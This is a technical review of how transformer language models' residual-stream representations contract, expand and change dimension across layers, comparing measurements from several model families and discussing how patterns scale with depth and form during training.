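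- The layer Jacobian shrinks perturbations. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input, and it describes what the layer does to a tiny change in the vector.

A model can contract in one sense while it expands in another. Suppose that two inputs have the following vectors in an early and a late layer:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of each vector | 10 | 40 |
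| Angle between them | 60° | 30° |
| Distance between them | 10 | 20.7 |

The distance between the two vectors has doubled and the angle between them has halved. The next sublayer's inputs are normalized, so they are more similar even though the vectors have moved apart.

A cloud can also lose effective rank without any two points moving closer. One common formula for effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i. It equals k when k directions have equal shares. If a cloud spreads equally along ten directions and a layer stretches one of them tenfold, that direction holds 92% of the variance and the effective rank falls from 10 to 1.6.

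Contraction in the first sense is not a general pattern, because the norm is still rising in the late layers of most of the measured models.

### What single layers do to a small disturbance

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For each layer, they averaged the 1,000 Jacobians and calculated the eigenvalues of the average. They count a direction as expanding if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value.

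Any contraction in Llama, OLMo and Gemma occurs in the middle layers, not near the end. In Llama, the share of expanding directions is lowest in layers 5 to 19, at 17% to 30%, and rises from layer 20. OLMo and Gemma show the same pattern, with a broad spread of eigenvalues in the early layers, contraction in the middle and re-expansion in the late layers.

The late rise could occur even if late layers amplify only weakly. A layer that wrote nothing to the stream would have the identity matrix as its Jacobian, with every eigenvalue equal to 1, and small random changes to that matrix would push about half of them above 1. Llama's Jacobians do get closer to the identity in the late layers, where the size of the block's own contribution relative to the full Jacobian is 0.52, down from 0.96 in the early layers. Normalization is expected to have this effect as the stream's norm grows.

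Late layers also nearly erase at least one direction. In Llama, the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest rises from between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers to between 100,000 and a million in the late layers, mostly because the smallest gain collapses. The largest stays fairly stable.

Three features of the method limit these results:

- Each block received a single token with no context. A head could then attend only to that token, so the Jacobians leave out how a disturbance changes where it attends.
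- The expanding share has no correction for norm growth. Between layers 4 and 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the norm grows by about 9.5% per layer, so a direction that grows by 5% counts as expanding although it shrinks relative to the stream.
- The paper gives two ranges for the expanding share. Its related-work section puts it between 33% and 61%, which does not fit the 17% to 30% in Llama's middle layers.

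A second set of measurements avoids the first two problems. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treated each layer of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M as a map on a whole 16-token context and divided the map's largest gain by the growth of the norm. In the fully trained models, this corrected gain averages about 10 per layer in Pythia-70M and 9 in Pythia-160M. Every layer, including the last, stretches at least one direction faster than the stream grows. The measurements cover only eight prompts and two very small models, but like the larger-scale measurements, they indicate that late layers do not shrink all disturbances.

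### What all the layers do together

Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers gives a different result. The product describes how a disturbance at the input changes the final vector. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the product's effective rank from its squared gains and found 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama and 5.9 out of 2,560 in Gemma. In OLMo it is about 42, compared with 326 before training.

About seven of Llama's input directions have gains large enough to dominate the total. The paper describes these as the only directions that survive from end to end, but the others may still pass through with smaller gains, as in the example of the ten-direction cloud. The stack therefore contracts in the sense of rank, which does not require it to shrink disturbances.

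In the two Pythia models Farid studied, a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grows about a thousandfold across all the layers. The reported averages imply that the norm of the context grows by a factor in the hundreds. Relative to that norm, the disturbance therefore grows less than about tenfold, and disturbances in every other direction grow less or shrink.

The norm correction has a weakness in Pythia, where the first token can have 10 to 42 times the typical norm. Even at 10 times, the first token in a 16-token context accounts for 87% of the sum of squared norms. The correction may therefore reflect the first token more than the rest of the text.

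The stack stretches disturbances much less than its individual layers would suggest because the directions that successive layers stretch most are poorly aligned. If they had aligned perfectly in Pythia-160M, the total stretch would have exceeded a factor of 10^13. Fernando and Guitchounts likewise found that, in Llama, the leading output directions of one layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next about as much as random directions would.

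### Removing the non-normal part

Eigenvalues alone do not determine how much a layer stretches a disturbance. The matrix below has two eigenvalues of 0.5, which suggests that it halves everything:

```
A = | 0.5   10  |
    | 0     0.5 |
```

But the matrix turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Its two gains are 10.02 and 0.025, so its effective rank is almost exactly 1. Replacing the 10 with 0 keeps both eigenvalues, makes both gains 0.5 and raises the effective rank to 2. The 10 is the non-normal part of the matrix. A normal matrix has no such part, so its gains equal the sizes of its eigenvalues.

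Fernando and Guitchounts made the same change to the averaged Jacobian of every layer. The Schur decomposition writes any matrix, in suitably rotated coordinates, as eigenvalues on the diagonal plus entries above it. They multiplied the entries above the diagonal by a factor c, left the eigenvalues and coordinates alone, and recalculated the effective rank of the product:

| Model | Non-normal part removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | Doubled (c = 2) |
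|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ from the earlier 6.7 and 42, probably because the two calculations multiply the layers from opposite ends and discard small gains along the way.

Removing the non-normal part raises the effective rank by a factor of 5.7 to 6.6 in all three models, an unusually close agreement between families. The resulting ranks vary more. OLMo returns almost to its untrained level of 326, while Llama and Gemma reach only about 1% and 1.5% of their width, so their eigenvalues alone produce a product with low effective rank. The paper's conclusion that the removal largely eliminates the bottleneck therefore fits OLMo better than the other two.

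Two controls show that the arrangement of the non-normal entries matters as well as their size. Replacing these entries with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. With the original entries but random coordinates for each layer, the effective rank was 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. The narrowing in OLMo thus depends on how the layers' coordinates relate to one another, while in Llama most of it comes from the structure within each layer. These experiments changed matrices, not the running models, so they do not show whether the models' predictions depend on the bottleneck.

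Another method gives a similar result in a smaller Llama model. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2025 study in which James Golden froze each nonlinear operation in Llama 3.2 3B at its current value, which makes the model exactly linear for a given input. A related measure of rank fell to between 1 and 3 over the full depth.

### Whether related prompts converge

A Jacobian describes the effect of tiny disturbances, but two different prompts can start far apart. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) compared whole prompts in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wrote 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens and used 30 of them in the convergence test, ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions.

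The convergence index is the average distance between prompts from different categories minus the average distance between prompts from the same category. It stays near zero in the early layers, rises from about the middle of the network, and peaks at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With shuffled category labels, the peak is 0.02 or 0.03.

Norm growth alone could produce such a rise, because tripling every vector would triple the index. The paper defines the index using plain distances, but according to its results section, every vector was first scaled to length 1. If so, norm growth does not explain the rise.

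The index still measures separation more than convergence. Suppose the average distance grows from 0.2 to 0.5 within a category and from 0.2 to 1.0 between categories. The index rises from 0 to 0.5 even though prompts in the same category have moved apart. A rising index shows that the model increasingly separates the categories, but only the within-category distance shows whether related prompts move closer together.

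The treatment of the first token is a more serious problem. The paper describes averaging the vectors of all tokens in a prompt, including the first. If the first token's vector in a ten-token prompt has length 30 and the other nine are unrelated vectors of length 1, those nine add up to a length of about 3, so the average points within 6° of the first token's vector. Massive activations occupy the same coordinates in every text, so after scaling to length 1, the averages of different prompts would lie only about 0.14 apart, and the index could not reach 0.4.

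If the first token dominated the averages, they would also hardly change direction from one layer to the next, with cosines of about 0.98 or more. Pandey and colleagues report cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half of GPT-2. The first token therefore does not seem to dominate their figures, although it should have under the procedure they describe, because GPT-2's residual stream is exceptionally large at that position. They write in one passage that they used only the final content token for single-word concepts, which might explain part of the mismatch. Repeating the measurement without first tokens would show whether the index depends on them.

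Some of the paper's other results need similar caution. For ambiguous words such as "bank", the paper reports that the distance between the vectors for two meanings grows by a factor of 5.6 by GPT-2's last layer, but the distances it gives, 0.11 and 0.67, imply a factor of 6.1. The accompanying figure's caption gives 6.5 and attributes it to "mock data". The paper also describes a control with an untrained model but gives no value of the convergence index for it.

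The cosines between neighboring layers do support the claim that trajectories move slowly in the middle layers. In GPT-2 the cosines are 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter, and they are higher in between. The paper reports the same three phases in TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. It uses the library's saved states, so the final norm may contribute to the late drop in GPT-2.

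### Documents separate while their summaries converge

Song and colleagues' results for eight trained models are stronger evidence on whether texts converge, because they exclude first tokens and others with exceptional norms. Such tokens can greatly reduce the measured dimension. If a cloud spreads evenly over 117 directions, adding one token in a thousand with 30 times the usual norm reduces its measured dimension to about 4.

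The authors describe each document at each layer by two numbers:

```
distinguishability u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)
dimension d_C        = (tr C)² / tr C²
```

Here δ is the document's average vector minus the average for all the other documents, C is the covariance of the token vectors within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Neither number changes if every vector doubles in length. The models come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite families.

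The rise in distinguishability with depth means that documents move apart relative to their internal spread. Tokens within a document also become slightly more alike. Their average cosine, after subtracting the average of the other documents, is roughly u/(√d_C + u). At the typical late values of u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, this is only 0.09, so the tokens are still far from merging into a single point.

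Tokens do not merge in GPT-2 either. Farid measured how closely the directions of a text's tokens agree, with 1 meaning they point the same way. In trained GPT-2 the value stays near 0.8 through all twelve blocks, whereas with random weights the tokens converge. The trained model's value is probably high throughout because the vectors share a common component, which Song and colleagues subtract.

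Song and colleagues nevertheless describe their trained models as contracting, in a sense different from all four meanings. They fitted an equation for how the pair (u, d_C) changes from layer to layer. Near the typical late values, deviations from the average path shrink by about 1.1% per layer, with an uncertainty range of 0.5% to 3%. At 1.1%, a deviation shrinks by a fifth over 20 layers. Separate fits for the eight models all show contraction, with a median of 2.7% per layer. With random weights, deviations grow by about 2.2% per layer.

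Two summary statistics contract, distinguishability and dimension, and two documents can reach the same values of both while their vectors lie far apart. The pull toward the common values is also weaker than the random variation from one layer to the next. Within these limits the result replicates well, since the late positions of the eight models typically differ from their average by only about 20%. But the numbers may not carry over to other settings. Pythia-1.4B ends with u = 0.63 and a dimension of 27, but its inputs were an eighth as long, and the paper warns against comparing the values directly.

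### Dimension peaks in the middle layers

In the same eight models, document dimension rises slightly at first and then declines gradually. Studies of intrinsic dimension have found a clearer rise and fall in more model families. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 even though it spreads along two directions, so intrinsic dimension can be far lower than effective rank.

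The TwoNN estimator estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty. Scaling all the distances by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so uniform norm growth does not affect the estimate.

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, applied this estimator to six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the last token of 50,000 Wikipedia sequences, each 100 words long, in five separate batches. All six models have a peak in the middle layers:

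| Model | Peak in the middle layers | Second peak in the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | No |
| OLMo 2 13B | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia 12B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | Yes |

The middle peak replicates across all six families, but only three show an uninterrupted decline after it. Output normalization does not explain the difference, because Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 both use it and only one of them shows the uninterrupted decline.

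*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the middle peak in dimension is much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar rise and fall in several open-weight models using a maximum-likelihood estimate, so the pattern does not depend on one estimator. It also occurs outside language models. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) finds that the dimension peaks in roughly the first third of the network in protein models, and that in both protein and image models it returns at the output to about its value at the input.

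*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak dimension of about 19 to 22 for six models from three families, with widths from 768 to 2,048. This suggests that the height of the peak also replicates and that width has little influence on it in these models. In GPT-2, the dimension then contracts toward the final layer. However, the peak value is not constant across language models and inputs. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues found that it largely follows input length and is higher for 100-word sequences than for sentences of 18 words or fewer.

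The updates that layers add to the residual stream have a similar profile. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) finds that MLP outputs vary along more directions in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones, in six models from four families. Lombardo and colleagues report that the rank of the updates falls in the late layers of seven of their eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. Narrower updates do not necessarily narrow the cloud, because the residual stream still carries what earlier layers added.

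### Which meaning replicates

| Meaning of contraction | Result in trained models | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Norm falls late | Only in some models and at exceptional tokens | Some EleutherAI models; first token in GPT-2 XL |
| Inputs move closer together | Documents separate instead | Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3, Granite |
| Cloud loses dimension after a middle peak | Yes | Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, GPT-2 |
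| | Yes, but with a second late peak | OLMo 2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 |
| Single late layers shrink disturbances | Not in general | Llama 3.1, OLMo 3, Gemma 4, Pythia |
| All layers together have low effective rank | Yes | Llama 3.1, OLMo 3, Gemma 4 |

The drop in dimension after a peak in the middle layers has the broadest support, although its shape in the late layers varies by family. The other contraction that replicates is the low effective rank of the full stack, but this rank is about seven times as high in OLMo 3 as in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 4.

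## How the patterns change with model size and depth

Comparing models of different sizes within one family isolates the effect of size better than comparing across families, because the developer keeps the vocabulary, data and block design the same and changes mainly the network's dimensions.

### What still varies within a family

Pythia is the most tightly controlled series. Every size saw the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, in batches of about two million tokens. *Pythia* lists the remaining differences, and dividing the tokens by each model's total parameters adds a further one:

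| Model | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.0010 | ~4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | ~1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | ~730 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | ~300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | ~210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | ~110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | ~43 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | ~25 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the learning rate falls eightfold and the number of training tokens per parameter falls about 170-fold. A pattern that develops slowly during training may therefore be more developed in the small models only because they trained on more tokens relative to their size.

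A few pairs of models come close to isolating width or depth. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32, so each pair differs in width but not depth. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths. These comparisons are imperfect because the learning rate or the number of attention heads also differs within each pair.

### Middle layers turn the vector less in deeper models

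Liu and colleagues plotted turning angle against relative depth for Pythia models with different numbers of layers. The first and last layers turn the vector by similarly large angles in every model, but the average turn of the middle layers shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen2.5 and OPT show the same qualitative pattern, except in OPT's last layer.

The table below applies this rule, starting from Pythia-410m's 26°. For comparison, it also gives the average middle turn under the square-root baseline for untrained models, with a starting norm of 1. Both columns are calculated, not measured.

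| Layers | One-over-depth rule | Square-root baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 103° | 29° |
| 12 | 52° | 23° |
| 24 | 26° | 18° |
| 36 | 17° | 15° |

The middle turns shrink with depth in both columns, so the shrinkage does not require training. From 12 to 36 layers, the baseline turn falls by a third and the one-over-depth turn by two thirds. The useful evidence about trained models is therefore how quickly their turns shrink with depth.

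The rule cannot be exact for shallow models, because it implies that every middle layer of a six-layer model turns the vector by 103°, more than the first and last layers do.

Depth may not be the only cause, because most of the deeper Pythia models are also wider. Pythia-1B is a good test because it has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers. Its middle layers should turn the vector by about 39° if depth sets the angle, but by less than 26° if total size does.

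### Three accounts of what extra layers do

Liu and colleagues compare three explanations of how a model uses additional layers:

- In compositional assembly, layers build on one another, and each new layer handles a higher level of abstraction. Simple inputs should then need fewer layers, and a deep model's early layers should resemble those of a shallow model with the same layer numbers.
- In procedural assembly, the layers approximate a smooth flow. More layers mean smaller and more accurate steps along the same curve.
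- In ensemble averaging, many layers attempt the same transformation, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel.

The shrinking turns are evidence against the first account, at least for the middle layers. If extra layers added new levels of abstraction, we would not expect the existing layers to take smaller steps. Also, very few token trajectories stop turning early.

The other two accounts both predict smaller steps in deeper models, but they differ in how neighboring steps relate. On a smooth path, consecutive steps point in nearly the same direction, whereas in Pythia they are only weakly correlated. Averaging allows weak correlation, because nearly orthogonal steps can still carry out a common transformation. Suppose each layer writes a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated error of length 3, both divided by the number of layers. The cosine between two steps is then 0.1,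 an angle of 84°. The shared parts add up to 1 at any depth, while the errors add up to 0.61 over 24 layers and 0.31 over 96.

The accounts also predict different effects of depth on loss, the model's prediction error. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error in the final vector.

| | Error per layer | Total error if layers err independently | Depth-related loss |
|---|---|---|---|
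| Smooth flow | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ^1.5 | 1/ℓ³ |
| Averaging | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ^0.5 | 1/ℓ |

Here ℓ is the number of layers. Doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth under a smooth flow and to a half under averaging.

### Testing the accounts in small networks

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with their small residual networks, called "students", which learned to imitate the output probabilities of a deeper "teacher". All the networks had a width of 32 and no attention. Some teachers had the same weights in every layer, which produces a smooth flow, while others had different random weights in each layer, which produces a jagged path.

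With jagged teachers, the students' loss fell as about 1/ℓ in all conditions tested. With smooth teachers, the exponent ranged from 1 to 3, depending on how sharply peaked the teacher's probabilities were. It was near 1 when they were sharply peaked, which the researchers attribute to unfinished training because the exponent kept rising as training continued.

The difference between the two cases was clearer in a second experiment, where each student block had two MLPs in succession and could follow a smooth curve more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with smooth teachers and stayed near 1 with jagged ones.

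The unfinished runs weaken the argument about language models, because an exponent of 1 could come from averaging or from a smooth flow that the model has not yet learned well. Liu and colleagues set the second possibility aside because they are interested in converged models, but developers usually stop training a language model when the compute budget runs out, even if the loss is still falling. The angle between steps does not settle which explanation is right either. It was smaller in students of smooth teachers than in students of jagged ones, but still far from zero.

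### The depth exponent in language models

For language models, Liu and colleagues used losses reconstructed from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data. They fitted the formula

```
L = c_m / m^α_m + c_ℓ / ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D / D^α_D + L_0
```

where m is the width, D is the number of training tokens and L_0 is the loss that no model can avoid. After leaving out the 40 data points with the highest loss, they had 203 points and obtained these exponents:

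| Source of loss | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Width | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Data | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The fit's average error is 0.4%. The depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is consistent with averaging and is six standard errors below the value of 3 expected for a well-trained smooth flow.

The depth exponent is less certain than the fit suggests. Depth and width rise together in the Chinchilla models, with depth growing roughly as width to the power 0.67, which makes their effects hard to separate with the formula. The estimates of uncertainty also disagree. Across 200 refits to random resamples of the data, the exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, one-fifteenth of the main fit's standard error.

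Counting only the ℓ − 2 middle layers changes the exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2. This change is well within the uncertainty, though Liu and colleagues take it as support for treating the first and last layers separately.

The exponents agree with an independent result from the Chinchilla study, which reported that the loss due to limited model size falls as N^(−0.34), where N is the parameter count. If width and depth both have an exponent of 1, scaling them in proportion is the best use of a fixed parameter budget. N then grows as ℓ³, and the loss due to limited model size falls as N^(−1/3).

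Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different tasks and averaging happens within each group. They corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about where it stands, then restored single vectors to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". In Pythia-12B, an early group of layers mattered at the landmark's name and a later group at the word "downtown". Five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" too little probability for the test to work. They conclude from a comparison of Pythia-12B with published results for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B that both groups contain more layers in deeper models, roughly in proportion to depth.

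### Three phases that grow at different rates

Of the three phases that Lombardo and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, only the middle one grows much with depth, according to their analysis. The eight models range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, a trained readout map corrects the vector so that the model's own output matrix can turn it into next-token scores:

```
corrected vector = (I + A_l) h_l + b_l
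```

Here I is the identity matrix, and A_l and b_l are learned. The training text contained 226 million tokens. The researchers ranked directions of the residual stream by how strongly A_l acts on them and kept the top 5%, 10% or 15%. They then compared the sets from neighboring layers, scoring identical sets 1 and orthogonal sets 0.

The score rises with depth, levels off and falls again, which marks the three phases:

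| Phase | Average share of depth | Effective rank | Positions where the uncorrected vector already gives the final top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | Rank of the vectors expands | About 1% |
| Second | 59% | Rank of the vectors holds | 3–10% |
| Third | 21% | Rank of the steps falls; rank of the vectors stays about level | 30–50% |

With the correction, the map's top prediction matches the final prediction at about 30% of positions after the first layer and about 56% in the second phase. The researchers conclude that the early layers set up several candidate tokens, the middle layers raise one above the others, and the last layers put it in a form that the output matrix can decode. They also say that effective rank expands, stabilizes and then concentrates, but this is accurate only if "concentrates" refers to the steps, because the cloud of vectors does not narrow in the third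 phase.

Lombardo and colleagues fitted a line to each phase's length against the model's number of layers. A slope of 0.89 means that the phase grows by 8.9 layers for every ten layers added to the model. If a phase kept its average share of depth in every model, its slope would equal that share.

| Layers added per ten extra layers | Qwen2.5 | OLMo 2 | If all phases stretched equally |
|---|---|---|---|
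| First phase | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Second phase | 8.9 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Third phase | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In Qwen2.5, ten extra layers add about one layer to the first phase, nine to the second and none to the third. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the first and third phases have a nearly fixed length in both families. But in OLMo 2 this holds at most for the third phase, because the first phase grows at least in proportion to the model's depth.

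Even in Qwen2.5, the result for the first phase is fragile. As depth increases from 28 to 64 layers, the fitted slope of 0.11 lengthens this phase by four layers, whereas growth in proportion to depth would lengthen it by seven. The difference is three layers, and the estimated boundaries move by one to three layers depending on how many directions the researchers keep. The result for the third phase is clearer, because proportional growth would add about eight layers and the fitted line adds none.

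The method places one phase boundary in each half of the network, so it would always produce three phases, even if a model had two or four. It also smooths the scores over a fixed number of layers, so a sudden change in the last layer would spread over several layers and look like a final phase of the same length in models of any depth.

### Matching the layers of shallow and deep models

The linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between two Qwen2.5 models suggest instead that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers. The researchers trained one map for every pairing of a layer in the 1.5B model, which has 28 layers, with a layer in the 14B model, which has 48. Each map predicts the larger model's vector from the smaller model's. The errors were smallest where both layers had the same relative depth. If the larger model used its extra layers for new computations,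 some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one, but the researchers did not find this.

The experiment took 80 GPU-days and used only one pair of models, which the paper lists as a limitation. The two models also had to share a vocabulary, which limits how widely the method can be applied.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, listed the ten nearest neighbors of each text by last-token vector. They measured the similarity of two layers by how much these lists overlapped, which requires no shared vocabulary or trained map between models. For every pair of models, similarity was highest along a diagonal of the layer-by-layer comparison,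 with earlier layers matching earlier layers and later layers matching later ones. The pattern was statistically significant.

In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B share seven of a text's ten nearest neighbors. Two random lists of ten would share a neighbor only about one time in twenty. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share six. But Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so the first pair sits at relative depths of 31% and 48%, while the layers in the second pair are each two short of the end. Wolfram and Schein accordingly describe the sequence as "stretched and squeezed" between models, a looser claim than uniform stretching, which would match layers at equal relative depths.

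### Fixed ends and a stretched middle

End phases of fixed length and exactly uniform stretching cannot both be true, but in practice they make similar predictions. Suppose a 28-layer Qwen model has phases of 6, 16 and 6 layers. With the slopes Lombardo and colleagues report, a 48-layer model would have phases of about 8, 34 and 6 layers, with boundaries after layers 8 and 42. Uniform stretching would put the boundaries after layers 10 and 38. The predictions differ by at most four layers out of 48 and nearly coincide in the middle of the network. A diagonal visible across the whole network is too imprecise to rule out either one.

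Better evidence comes from Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, who located three landmarks in Qwen2.5 models. The first is the layer where the cosine between step and residual stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to a layer's vector. One is the layer where the gap between its probabilities and the final ones drops below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where its top five tokens first overlap sufficiently with the final top five. The ranges below cover three sets of test questions:

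| Base model | Layers | Sign change, as a share of depth | Layers left after the gap halves | Layers left after the top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 4–7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43–0.61 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.58–0.65 | 5–7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.69–0.73 | 3–6 | 2–4 |

The sign change occurs at a similar relative depth across models, although somewhat later in the largest one. The two logit-lens landmarks are two to seven layers from the end in both 28-layer and 64-layer models. Hu and colleagues note that the relative position of these landmarks rises slightly in larger models. A fixed distance from the end would produce such a rise. For example, a landmark five layers from the end is at 82% of the depth in a 28-layer model and 92% in a 64-layer one.

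The Qwen2.5 results therefore fit well with a middle section that gets longer in deeper models and a final section of fixed length. However, both lines of evidence for the fixed-length ending come from that family, and OLMo 2 supports it less strongly. In Pythia, the large last turn stays within one layer at every size, which also suggests a fixed-length ending, but a much shorter one.

Pandey and colleagues place their phase boundaries at fixed fractions of depth, but their three models have only 12 to 28 layers. In that range, an ending with a fixed number of layers and one proportional to depth would differ by only a few layers, so this result does not count against a fixed-length ending.

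### What changes effective depth

Hu and colleagues use their landmarks to measure "effective depth", the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. Larger Qwen2.5 models have more layers both before and after this point. Width seems to matter little. The 7B model is more than twice as wide as the 1.5B model but has the same number of layers, and the two models' sign changes fall at the same layer on two of the three question sets.

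Training a model to reason at length does not move the sign change much either. Hu and colleagues compared base models with versions that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. After this training, the sign change came at most one layer earlier in the 14B model and at most four layers earlier in the 32B model. The gains from such training probably come from writing out more steps, not from using more layers per token. The logit-lens measure is less stable. On grade-school mathematics, it gives an effective depth of layer 1 for the 1.5B reasoning model, compared with layer 22 for the base model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can be erratic.

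Harder problems did not consistently move the landmarks to later layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the sign change occurred at layer 27 on commonsense questions and at layer 30 on both grade-school mathematics and harder competition problems. The type of task may therefore shift it slightly.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) qualifies this conclusion by varying the number of reasoning steps needed to solve a relational problem. In most families the differences are small and inconsistent, but in almost all sizes of Pythia, the cosine between step and stream is markedly lower on problems that need more reasoning steps. The paper's interpretation is that these models do more new computation on harder problems. Pythia models may therefore respond to difficulty in a way that Qwen2.5 models do not, though a lower cosine shows only that the steps change direction relative to the stream,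 not that the model uses more layers.

Another measure of effective depth varies more with model family than with size, at least in Pythia and OLMo 2. The layer-similarity score in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, which falls as the layers' updates become more correlated, is below its value for orthogonal updates by 23–28% in Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 40–41% in OLMo 2 models from 1 to 13 billion, and 32–44% in Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion.

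Reusing a model's layers or adding layers during training has clearer effects. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) counts the blocks that meaningfully influence the prediction. Running the same blocks in a loop raised this count faster than adding new blocks did. At the largest compute budget, the count was 18 with looping and 14 with new blocks. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* examines models that start shallow and gain layers in the middle during training. These models use their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start, and their residual streams have a different structure. Part of the usual depth profile therefore depends on how a model is trained, not only on its final number of layers.

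## How the patterns form during training, and whether they recur across random seeds

Saved checkpoints show which depth patterns already exist in a model's random starting weights and when the others appear.

### Models with public checkpoints

Most developers release only final weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from Pythia and OLMo. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before training), at every power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with the same 154 checkpoints per run. Stanford researchers trained ten GPT-2 models, five small and five medium. *PolyPythias* reports 600 intermediate checkpoints for each of the ten, but *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language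 Acquisition* (2026) lists them only for the small models.

An untrained copy of a model is the right baseline because it differs from the trained model only in its weights. If both show a pattern, training did not create it. Fernando and Guitchounts found such a pattern in OLMo 3 7B. They sorted the coordinates of the residual stream into groups whose values rise and fall together across texts. These groups accounted for more of the layer Jacobians' structure than random groups did. The effect was present in all 32 layers of the untrained model, and it was stronger there than in any trained model they tested.

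The untrained copy has to come from the same family as the trained model. OLMo 3 keeps the output normalization that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, so an untrained OLMo 3 is not a baseline for pre-norm models such as Pythia or Llama.

### Norms rise, peak and fall

*Basic facts about language models during training*, published in 2023 by the AI safety company Conjecture, is an early account of how Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters change during training. The researchers recorded the largest absolute value in the residual stream on a random batch of text. This value rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then slowly declined. In the 160-million-parameter model, the peak came later and the decline was gentler than in a smaller model.

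These largest values are small in the first two blocks, large and level through the middle, and small again at the end. They probably belong to the first token rather than a typical one.

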